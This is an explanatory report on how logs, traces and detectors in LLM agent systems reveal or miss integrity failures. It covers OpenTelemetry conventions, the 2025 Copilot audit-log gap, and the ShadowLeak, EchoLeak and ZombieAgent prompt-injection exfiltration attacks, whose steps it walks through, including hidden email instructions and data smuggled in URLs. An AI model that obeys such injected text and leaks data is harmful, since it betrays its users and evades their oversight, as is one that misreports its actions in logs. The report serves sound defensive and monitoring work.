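# Telemetry gaps in AI systems: what tool-call logs, injection detectors and cost monitors reveal about integrity failures

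## How an LLM application works and what its telemetry records

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. An LLM application is the software built around such a model, for example a customer-service chat or a coding assistant. Many of these applications let the model make tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do something, such as read a file, query a database or send an email. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input and carries out its tool calls. The provider is the company that runs the model or AI service, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or product.

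Telemetry is the data a running system records about itself, in the form of logs (lists of events), measurements (such as requests per second) and traces, which link the records of all steps taken for one request. Engineers have long used it to check whether a web service is up, how fast it responds and how often it fails. An LLM application can also go wrong while responding promptly and without errors. Text hidden in a document can redirect an agent, data can leave through a tool call, and a loop of model calls can run up a large bill. Whether anyone notices these failures depends on what the application records.

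### One request through an agent

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read their mailboxes and send email for them. Maria, who works in accounts, asks it to summarise this morning's mail from suppliers and send the summary to Tom.

The harness first builds the model's input by joining the deployer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the earlier conversation and Maria's message. In a step called retrieval, it may also search the company's documents and add what looks relevant, here a list of approved suppliers. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. Providers usually bill by the token.

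The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the first model call returns a structured request to run the tool `read_mail` for today's supplier messages. The harness checks whether its rules allow the call, then runs it with a credential (a key or token that the mail server accepts as proof of access). The harness appends the text of the six returned messages to the input and calls the model again, which this time requests to run `send_email` with Tom's address and a summary. The mail server accepts the message, the harness appends the confirmation, and a third model call produces the answer that Maria sees.

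This one request took three model calls and two tool calls. From the second model call onward, the input includes text written by people outside the company.

### Why the monitors stay green

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes the model follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. The programmer Simon Willison identified this class of attack in 2022. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email, web page or tool result. In the mailbox example, one of the six supplier messages could contain a paragraph asking any AI assistant to forward the October invoices to an outside address. If the model obeys, the second model call returns a request to email the invoices to that address. The run then continues, Tom gets his summary, and Maria gets the answer she expected.

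A conventional monitor would show nothing wrong with this run. The uptime check passes because the service answers. The error rate stays at zero because the mailbox opened, the model responded, and the mail server accepted both messages. The extra email adds a model call and a tool call, which take perhaps a few seconds, and agent runs vary by more than that. Microsoft described a similar case on its security blog in March 2026. A research agent fetches a web page with hidden instructions and passes the content to an email agent, which forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. No failure, error or alert follows. According to Microsoft's guidance for developers, a deployer learns little about how well an AI system works from its uptime or error rate.

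If the harness had blocked the email, the block would probably have appeared somewhere as an error. An error monitor is therefore more likely to register a failed attack than a successful one.

The audit log, which records who did what, may not help a security team either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Each log entry carries the identity of a trusted agent, so the log looks legitimate and the attack is detected late. The same mechanism applies to the mailbox, where the stranger's email goes out under Maria's name with Maria's permissions.

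### Integrity

Information security has traditionally had three aims. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to data can read it. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system's behaviour without authority, and that the system does what its legitimate users asked. Uptime and error monitors were built to track availability, and they do this well.

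Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier argued in October 2025 that today's agents lack integrity of input, processing and output. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, their essay on Schneier on Security, starts from the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed as a model of decision-making for fighter pilots. An enemy needed stealth or jamming to fool a pilot's radar, but anyone can write the text that an agent observes. For the mailbox assistant, input integrity would mean that it treats Maria's words, but not a stranger's, as instructions. Processing integrity would mean that each requested action follows from her task, and output integrity would mean that the assistant sends only emails she authorised.

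Raghavan and Schneier conclude that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" because a language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and no mechanism marks some of those tokens as privileged. A deployer can put markers around untrusted text or rank instructions by source, but an attacker can write the same markers or claim the higher rank. Memory can also carry an injection beyond the original conversation, since a summary of that conversation may include the injected text.

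The essay argues from how the systems are designed and contains no measurements, so it cannot establish how often agents in use follow injected text. One reader commented that people are unreliable too, yet shops and hospitals work pretty well. The objection is fair, and telemetry is relevant to it because organisations get dependable work from fallible staff partly by keeping accounts and checking them.

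An integrity failure occurs when a system acts on corrupted input, when it does something its user or operator did not authorise, or when its records misstate what it did. Misstated records count because an investigator who cannot trust the log has little other evidence of what happened.

### A complete record of one tool call

The table shows one complete record for the injected email, with everything the assistant would have to record for someone to see the stolen invoices. The values are invented, and the cost assumes prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

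| Field | Value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | When the action happened, and what came before and after it |
| User | Maria, accounts department | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent | mailbox-assistant, version 14; run 7f3a, tool call 2 | Which software acted, and which other steps belong to the same request |
| Tool | `send_email` | What kind of action it was |
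| Arguments | To: an address outside the company; attachment: October invoices | What exactly left, and where it went |
| Origin of preceding text | Maria's message; result of tool call 1, including message 5 of 6 from an external, unverified sender | Whose words were in the model's input when it made the request |
| Permission decision | Allowed under the rule "may send mail for user"; no human approval | Which rule or person let the action through |
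| Result | Success; the mail server accepted the message | Whether the action took effect |
| Tokens | 6,420 in, 85 out | How much text the model processed to produce the request |
| Cost | $0.0205 | What the step adds to the bill |

Most of these entries look normal. Maria is a real employee, the assistant is allowed to send mail, the server accepted the message, and the two-cent cost is negligible. Two fields together make the record suspicious. The arguments name an outside address, and the preceding text includes a message from an unverified outsider. Without those two fields, the record would look like that of the email to Tom.

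The origin field lists the text that was present when the model made its request, but does not show which text caused the request. The model processes its whole input together, so an investigator who sees message 5 in the list has a lead, but must still compare its wording with the request's arguments and with what Maria asked. That comparison requires the content of the messages as well as their labels. Microsoft therefore advises deployers to log prompts and responses, the tools invoked and their arguments, the permissions in force, and the source and trust level of every component of the input.

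Tokens and cost strictly belong to the model call that requested the tool, because a tool call such as sending an email consumes no tokens. Linking them to the tool call lets a deployer see which actions, users or runs account for the spending.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

If every vendor names these fields differently, a deployer with several AI products has to translate between the names before it can search its records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software emits telemetry, has been working on common field names for AI systems since April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). The project calls these names semantic conventions.

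A trace is made up of nested spans, each a timed record of one operation. For Maria's request, an `invoke_agent` span would cover the whole run, with a `chat` span inside it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. Coding assistants already export telemetry through OpenTelemetry, but they differ in what they export. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists traces, metrics and events for VS Code Copilot, log events and metrics for OpenAI's Codex, and log events, metrics and beta traces for Anthropic's Claude Code.

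OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording tool arguments, tool results, and the model's input and output opt-in, because they are often large and may be sensitive. A deployer has three choices: record no content, record it on the spans themselves, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference on the span. The specification recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or large volumes. Greptime, a database vendor, writes that most production teams end up using separate storage, but gives no figure.

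The specification's fields cover less than the worked record. For a tool call, the specification requires the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. It recommends the tool's name and an identifier for the call. Token counts are recorded with the model call, and a deployer can estimate cost from them. In April 2026, the field list for a tool call had no entry for the user, the permission decision or the origin of the preceding text, though developers can add such fields. With default settings, the theft of the invoices would leave a span recording roughly that `send_email` ran at 09:14:07 without error. The email to Tom would leave the same span except for a timestamp a few seconds later.

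Coverage also depends on each application, because a convention specifies what a record should look like, but some code must still emit it. When an application runs tools in its own code, OpenTelemetry asks developers to manually add the spans that automatic instrumentation misses. Traces can also break between systems. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and outside services. Without further work, the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces with nothing to link them. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions address this by having both sides pass along a shared trace identifier.

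The project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and still labels them "Development", meaning they may change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. The project has already renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. An alert that filters on the old name would miss records that use the new one, without raising an error.

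### The case for monitoring the whole system

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers should treat compromise as a normal operating condition and prepare to detect it, because no substantial software is free of defects and language models add failure modes nobody can fully remove. The approach is based on endpoint detection and response, the established practice in which security teams continuously watch a company's computers and follow set procedures when something looks wrong.

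They divide a run into eight stages, which fit the mailbox assistant as follows:

1. Maria submits her request.
2. The client, their word for the harness, asks which tools are available.
3. The client sends the assembled input to the model, which may draw on documents or stored memory (a sub-stage they label 3*).
4. The model returns an intermediate response with a plan of tool calls.
5. The client runs the tools and gathers the results.
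6. The client assembles the final prompt.
7. The model returns its final response.
8. The client delivers the answer to Maria.

Stages 3 to 5 can repeat many times. For each of fourteen kinds of threat, the paper lists which signals to record and at which stages.

One of their examples of injection is an email search that returns a message containing a claim that the search failed and a request that the agent delete a project folder. At stage 5, a monitor can check whether the tool's output has the expected fields, types and lengths, and whether text that should be data contains commands. At stage 3*, it can log where each retrieved document came from and whether it recently changed. At stages 3 and 6, it can record where outside text sits in the prompt, since models are more likely to follow text near the end.

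Detecting leakage requires other records. At stages 3* and 5, the application would log which user's query retrieved which document, so that a reviewer can check the user against the document's access list. At stages 7 and 8, it would scan answers for personal data and compare the raw response with the version the user received. To detect runaway use, Zhang and colleagues propose counting steps and tokens per request and tool calls per prompt, and comparing each user's cost with a baseline. They give 100,000 tokens as an example threshold for one request.

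Testing a system beforehand and filtering its inputs and outputs are not enough. Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is done intermittently and covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Guardrails, the filters and rules that block unsafe inputs, outputs or actions, check one item or short sequence at a time and can miss a failure that spans several stages. Better training helps, but no model is perfect. Zhang and colleagues want to keep all three and add monitoring.

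The argument for coverage across stages is convincing. In the mailbox example, the outside email looks harmless at stage 5 until someone connects it with the sending that follows. But this is a position paper, with no experiment or detection rates to show whether the proposed signals work. Several of them require the model's internal states, which a deployer renting a closed model cannot see, and the paper calls for providers to give outside observers more access. It also acknowledges that a legitimate complex instruction can look just like a malicious one, so a strict monitor will annoy users and a lax one will let attacks through. Using a second language model to inspect everything would slow the application down, so the paper proposes running fast, fixed checks first and reserving the slower analysis for risky or ambiguous cases.

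Logging more data can expose sensitive information. In another of the paper's examples, a travel agent books a flight correctly, but its logging system stores the customer's card number and security code in plain text, where internal staff can read them. Governments still lean towards recording more. The Australian agency and its partners tell operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, TechInformed reported. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adds alerts for high token use to that list.

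### Six measurements

A deployer with all this in place still needs to know whether it works. It can mostly find out from six quantities, each calculated from counts or clock times with simple arithmetic.

The first is log completeness, the share of actions actually taken that appear in the log.

Log completeness = actions in the log ÷ actions taken

If the assistant sends 200 emails in a day and the log contains 188 of them, completeness is 94%. The total is hard to establish because it can't be counted from a log that may be missing emails. The deployer needs an independent source, here the mail server's list of sent messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events that the client emitted with those that the analytics system received. That check finds records lost or altered on the way, but it misses actions for which the client never emitted an event.

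The next three measurements concern a detector, a program that flags items it classifies as harmful. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 harmless emails in a week and 10 harmful ones that carry out injected instructions. The detector flags 20 of the harmless emails and 7 of the harmful ones.

False-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

Miss rate = harmful items not flagged ÷ all harmful items = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

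Precision = harmful items flagged ÷ all items flagged = 7 ÷ 27 ≈ 26%

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that are flagged, and people often confuse it with the share of alerts that are false. In this example the rate is 2%, yet 20 of the 27 alerts are false because harmless emails far outnumber harmful ones. Precision falls further as attacks become rarer. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because in live operation nobody has a list of the attacks that went unnoticed. Testers therefore have to plant known attacks and count how many the detector flags, and the result holds for attacks like the planted ones.

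Time-to-detect runs from the start of a failure to the first alert about it.

Time-to-detect = time of first alert − time the failure began

If the invoices leave at 09:14 and the first alert arrives at 11:44, time-to-detect is two and a half hours. An evaluator has to choose the starting point in advance, because the poisoned message may have been in the mailbox for days before the assistant read it. Averaging over incidents also makes the monitoring look better than it is, because undetected failures have no alert time and are left out of the calculation.

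Time-to-revoke runs from the decision to withdraw a credential to the last request that the credential is able to make.

Time-to-revoke = time of last accepted request − time of the decision to revoke

Suppose the security team decides at 12:00 to withdraw the assistant's access to the mail server, an administrator deletes the token at 12:05, and the server accepts the last request made with it at 12:23. Time-to-revoke is 23 minutes, although the administrator's screen showed the token as deleted after five. The ordinary log gives only a lower bound, because a credential may keep working after its last recorded use. To measure the full delay, a tester revokes their own credential and keeps sending requests with it until the server has stopped accepting them for good.

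## Microsoft 365 Copilot: file reads missing from the audit log

Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft 365, where many organisations keep their email and documents. When an employee asks it to summarise a report, Copilot finds the file in the company's storage and reads it. Until August 2025, some of these reads left no file name in the audit log, which customers use to check who opened which files.

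The Microsoft 365 audit log records what users and administrators do, such as opening a file or changing a setting. Microsoft turns it on by default. Security teams search it after a suspected theft, and compliance staff use it to show who has seen sensitive data.

Each use of Copilot should add a `CopilotInteraction` entry to the audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, the entry records the user, the time and the application. Its `AccessedResources` field lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the request. For each item, the field can give the location, the sensitivity label, the action (such as reading), whether the action succeeded, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in the item. The entry includes identifiers for the prompt and the answer, but not their text.

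### The fault and its disclosure

Under the 2025 fault, Copilot could read a file without the audit log naming it, depending on how Copilot presented its answer. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed this while testing a product feature that relied on the log. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that the fault could occur by chance, so any organisation using Copilot probably had gaps. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the log had an entry for the interaction but the entry lacked the file's name. This is more precise than some news reports, which said that Copilot left no entry at all.

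Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the problem a year earlier. A German news report, heise's *AI assistant*, says he did so at the Black Hat security conference.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Bargury describes the fault in a talk at Black Hat |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds the fault and reports it to Microsoft |
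| 10 July | Korman sees that Copilot's behaviour has changed, while Microsoft's tracker still gives the report's status as "reproducing" |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells Korman when to expect the full fix |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells Korman that it does not plan to inform customers |
| 17 August | Microsoft releases the fix |
| 18 August | First day on which Microsoft allows Korman to publish |
| 22 August | Office 365 IT Pros tests the fix and finds the file details in the log |

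Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that security teams follow. Microsoft replied that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted the company's own policy. Microsoft had introduced CVE numbers for its cloud services in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), and TechBriefly (2025) quotes the company's promise to issue them for critical vulnerabilities whether or not customers need to act. Microsoft then said it had rated the fault "important", one level below "critical".

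Korman accepts that the second answer fits the policy, but he thinks Microsoft should judge each vulnerability individually instead of applying a blanket rule by rating. He mainly objects that Microsoft did not tell customers their logs might be wrong. Microsoft would find it hard to defend that silence by arguing that customers did not need to take any action.

 The automatic update corrected later entries, but only a notice could have warned customers not to rely on the earlier ones.

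Microsoft had given such a notice before. In 2024, it told customers in *MC720180* that the `AccessedResources` field had been empty whenever someone used Copilot in a meeting, and that the field would now link to the meeting's recording. Administrators who read the notice knew which log entries were unreliable and when the problem would end.

Customers could not easily find the 2025 gaps by searching for entries with an empty `AccessedResources` list, because normal entries can have one too. Microsoft's documentation shows such an entry for a use of Copilot in Word. Korman does not say how many entries were affected, so the log's completeness before the fix is unknown.

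Office 365 IT Pros also found that the copies of Copilot conversations that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes for compliance searches now include the list of files Copilot consulted. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a playbook for investigating incidents involving Copilot. The announcement describes the existing telemetry as a foundation for reconstructing what happened and does not mention the 2025 gap.

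### Why a partial log misleads

When a log looks complete, an investigator will usually take a missing entry to mean that nobody opened the file. If the investigator knew that no log existed, they would look elsewhere, for example at the employee's laptop, and treat every file the employee could open as possibly exposed.

Korman gives the example of an employee who leaves to start a competing company. Suppose that employee had used Copilot to read 15 confidential files, but the log names only 12. The investigator will probably report a theft of 12 files and close the case. TechInformed reported that Microsoft's playbook tells investigators to judge an incident's "blast radius", meaning how far the damage extends, from the resources the log lists.

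In court, the main effect of the gap is that a missing entry no longer supports a claim that an employee never saw a file. An entry that names a file is still good evidence that Copilot read it. Missing names can also limit what the other side gets to see, because it may never learn of a file that the log omits. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that records of Copilot's file access could bring those files within a demand for documents.

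Missing log entries matter more for regulated data, because an organisation may have to prove who had access to it. Korman points to companies subject to HIPAA, the US law on health information, that rely on Microsoft's log to meet some of the law's technical requirements. If a hospital used an incomplete log to decide whose records an intruder had read, it could fail to inform some of the affected patients.

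### Where to write the record

The fault suggests that Copilot compiled the list of files from something connected with the answer, although Microsoft gave Korman no technical explanation. In a safer design, the component that accesses a file records the access as it happens, so that nothing later, including the wording of the answer, can affect whether the entry exists.

In the mailbox assistant from the previous section, two components could do this. The mail server can record which message it released and to which credential, but not which request from Maria led to the release. The harness can record the request and the tool call, but only for actions that pass through it. A deployer can have both components write log entries and attach the same request identifier to each entry. The model should write neither entry, because it may misreport what it read or why it acted (Shah and Kathrotia,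 2026, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logging package for Python agents that applies much of this rule. The package wraps each of the agent's public methods (the functions that other code can call) in code that records that the method has started, runs it, and records its completion or error. A start without a matching end therefore means that the call was interrupted or a log entry was lost.

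AgentTrace sorts its records into three groups, which the paper calls surfaces:

- The operational surface holds method calls, with summaries of their arguments and results and the time they took.
- The cognitive surface holds prompts, completions and any reasoning or plans that the package can extract from the model's output.
- The contextual surface holds exchanges with outside systems, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

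The cognitive records can help explain an action, but the model wrote their content, so an investigator has to check them against the other two groups.

The paper says that AgentTrace adds little overhead, but the paper reports no measurements of speed, completeness or usefulness in an investigation. AgentTrace is also less useful as an audit log because the agent carries on if writing a record fails. That suits debugging, where a broken logger should not stop the product. For access to medical records, a deployer might prefer that the storage service release a file only after saving the log entry, although a logging outage would then stop the work too.

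### Append-only and hash-chained logs

An attacker who gets into a system may try to change its log. An append-only log accepts new entries but offers no way to edit or delete old ones. AgentTrace writes its local files this way. Software enforces this restriction, so someone with full control of the storage may still be able to alter the file.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length value, and even a small change to the text produces a different value. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

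hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the value that went into entry 6. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the whole store could recompute every hash from entry 5 onward, or delete the most recent entries and leave a valid shorter chain. To catch this, the deployer signs the hashes with a key the attacker does not have, or regularly saves the latest hash somewhere else.

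Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems that do this for agents. Agent Flight Recorder chains an agent's actions and can publish periodic hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions and reordering. AEGIS holds high-risk tool calls for human approval and records each decision in a signed chain. One hash-chained action log added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

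Neither technique would have exposed the Copilot fault. A hash chain protects the entries that software has written, but it cannot show that the software failed to write one. If the software writes an entry with an empty file list, the chain preserves the empty list and every later check succeeds.

### Recording more than tool calls

Shah and Kathrotia of Google argue that even a complete log of tool calls is too narrow. An agent that runs for many steps also summarises its earlier conversation to save space, stores notes in memory, loads them in later sessions and passes tasks to other agents. A summary can drop a restriction the user set, and a stored note can lose the label showing it came from an untrusted web page.

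They call each such movement of information a state transfer and distinguish eight kinds. For each transfer, the harness writes a hash-chained record of the time, the component that acted, the approval in force, the sources and trust labels of the inputs and outputs, and the result of any checks. Most checks are simple comparisons, but some need a second model, for example to judge whether a reworded summary still contains the user's restriction.

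They tested the design on 240 multi-step agent runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault. The six kinds of fault included injected instructions with a forged source, restrictions lost in a summary, and reuse of an old approval. The table compares their records with a log that contains only tool calls and with spans that follow OpenTelemetry's AI conventions.

| Records available | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
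|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| State transfers, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry spans produced false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked unauthorised. Writing a state-transfer record took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the kind of transfer. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte.

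The gap between the rows is large partly because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the transfers their system records, and several of these faults leave little trace in a tool-call log. Zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5%. They have not yet tested the system on live work.

The 98.3% detection rate does not measure how complete the log is. None of the six kinds of fault involved an action that bypasses the harness, and Shah and Kathrotia list such unlogged channels as an open problem.

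### Testing completeness with a second log

Reconciliation finds missing log entries by comparing two logs of the same actions. If a company's storage service records 1,000 file reads by an AI assistant in one day, and only 940 of them match an entry in the assistant's own log by file, user and approximate time, the other 60 may be missing from that log.

The assistant's log is then 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% complete.

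The company now has a list of the 60 missing reads and can look for what they share, such as a file type or assistant version. Comparing only the totals would be less reliable. If the assistant's log also held 20 entries that match no read in storage, its total would be 960, and completeness would appear to be 96%.

The two logs have to be independent, because if the storage service relied on the assistant to report reads, both logs would miss the same ones. They also have to count the same events. In a post on Microsoft's forum, *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, an administrator described log entries created when the browser preloaded files the user never opened. Such reads would look like gaps in a log that records only deliberate requests.

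According to Korman, a file read by Copilot appears by design only in the `CopilotInteraction` entry, not as an ordinary file access by the user. He considers this correct, since the user did not open the file directly. But when the Copilot entry omits the file's name, there is no ordinary file-access entry to reveal the omission, so customers may not have had a second log to compare.

A customer can still perform known actions and check that each one appears in the log. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), by the monitoring company Datadog, describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then waited 24 hours for delayed entries. The log was missing four kinds of action that Microsoft documents as logged, including changes to an agent's login requirement and to the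 logging of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could therefore have exposed an agent to outsiders without leaving a record of the change.

Microsoft rated this fault "important" too, and fixed it. In October 2025, Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of action appeared in the log, but when it repeated the test in November, two were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but the entries still appeared only some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

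## ShadowLeak: a leak that the customer's own logs could not show

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their own accounts, such as Gmail. In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed an attack it named ShadowLeak, in which one email with hidden instructions could make Deep Research send data from a connected mailbox to an attacker.

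In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the customer keeps no log. Copilot's customers, by contrast, had a log of the relevant events, though some entries were incomplete. ShadowLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Radware reports no real victims.

### How the data left

The attack in Radware's *ShadowLeak* has five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email about a staff matter. It also contains instructions for an AI agent, in text the employee cannot see.
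2. Later, the employee asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails for information about a new hire.
3. The agent, running on OpenAI's servers, reads the mailbox. It finds the attacker's email and a genuine one from the personnel department with an employee's name and home address.
4. The agent follows the hidden instructions and opens a page on the attacker's server, with the name and home address encoded in the page's web address.
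5. The attacker reads the data from the server's own list of requests, and the employee sees no sign of the leak.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the victim does not have to click on anything.

OpenAI's safeguards blocked the first attempts. Radware reports in its 18 September advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), that a simple instruction succeeded roughly half the time. The final version worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware does not say how many it ran.

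Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes vulnerability reports to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware has confirmed that the attack no longer works, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack*.

### EchoLeak: a leak through the employee's browser

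EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with an email, but the data left through the employee's browser. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and the attack was publicly disclosed on 11 June.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for Aim Labs, describes the EchoLeak attack. When an employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and added an image to its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. Browsers fetch images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data.

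Microsoft had restricted the sites from which the Copilot page could load images, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

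### What each party could have recorded

The table follows from the two paths. It lists what each party was in a position to record, whether or not it did so.

| Where the record is kept | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway, which checks incoming email | The attacker's email, with sender and full text | The attacker's email, including the invisible text |
| Endpoint (the employee's computer) | Copilot's answer, and the browser's request to Teams with the data in the address | The employee's question and the finished report |
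| Corporate network | A connection to Teams; the full address only if the company decrypts its traffic | A connection to ChatGPT |
| Provider | The documents Copilot retrieved, its answer, and the request that Teams passed on | The emails the agent read, and its request to the attacker's server |

With EchoLeak, a security team that kept complete browser records could have found the stolen data in a web address, but it would have needed a reason to look, because requests to Teams are routine for Microsoft 365 customers. With ShadowLeak, only OpenAI and the attacker could have recorded the outgoing request. Google, which hosted the mailbox, could have recorded that ChatGPT read the messages, but ChatGPT would have left the same record when handling a harmless request.

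Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from stressing that ordinary security tools cannot see such a leak. But its claim here follows directly from where the request originated.

The mail gateway had the best early evidence in both attacks because it received the malicious instructions. But detectors that scan incoming text can miss such instructions. Aim Labs worded its email as if it were addressed to a person, and Microsoft's injection detector let it through.

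### Records that providers share with customers

The provider holds the best evidence, so the customer depends on what the provider chooses to share. Microsoft's audit log could have named the EchoLeak email, but at the time the log still had the fault that Korman later reported. The email instructed Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the log might have omitted the one item an investigator needed.

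Since 2024, ChatGPT Enterprise customers have been able to export conversations to their own security tools through OpenAI's Compliance API. An export that contained only the employee's question and the finished report would not expose ShadowLeak. It would also need to include the full URL of every address the agent opened and the time it was opened, and OpenAI would need to still have that record when the customer asked for it.

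Radware advises customers to log every agent action, including who requested it and why. A company can do this for agents whose harness it runs, but OpenAI runs the harness for Deep Research.

### Later variants

Radware reported a successor to ShadowLeak on 26 September 2025, eight days after it published the first attack. By then, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. *ZombieAgent* (Radware, 2026) describes the new attack, which instead leaked data in very small pieces through a series of fixed addresses that the attacker had prepared. Another version planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory so the leak continued in later conversations. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware announced it on 8 January 2026. In the meantime, Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) had described seven other vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to extract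 personal data.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained a stricter rule three weeks after the ZombieAgent announcement. An agent may automatically open an exact address only if a separate web crawler has already found it on the public web. The crawler has no access to conversations, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve a warning. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, a check of this kind covers Deep Research's searches and page visits.

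The warning goes to the user. OpenAI's post does not mention any record for the user's employer, whose security team would want to know that an agent had tried to open such an address. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, attacks have become more complex but the problem remains unsolved.

Anthropic's Claude had a related flaw. It could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Willison (2026) reported in July that the researcher Ayush Paul had used links inside fetched pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

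### Signals of a leak

#### Outbound requests

The most direct evidence is a log that records the destination and full arguments of every outbound request. For ShadowLeak, it would have included the address of an unfamiliar server and an encoded string. Whoever runs the harness is best placed to keep this log.

A list of destinations is much less useful without the arguments, because attackers can send data to services the victim already trusts. Willison describes two cases from January 2026. The email assistant Superhuman sent the contents of a user's messages to an attacker's Google Form. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Both destinations belonged to familiar companies, so only the form's address or the account key would have looked wrong.

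The log also misses requests that other software makes. Chat apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch previews of links in messages, so an agent that puts private data into a link can leak it as soon as its reply appears, according to the security company PromptArmor. The agent's log would contain the reply but not the request, which comes from the chat app. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar flaw in May 2026. It could email the user without approval, and images in that email could send data out when the user opened it. The agent's log would show this as a message to its own user.

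#### A private read followed by a new destination

A monitor can instead look for an agent that reads private data and then contacts a destination it has not used before. ShadowLeak fits this pattern, but so does much of Deep Research's legitimate work, which involves reading a user's material and visiting new websites. The rule would probably raise many false alarms there. It would better suit an agent with a narrow job, such as a payroll assistant, which rarely has a reason to contact a new server.

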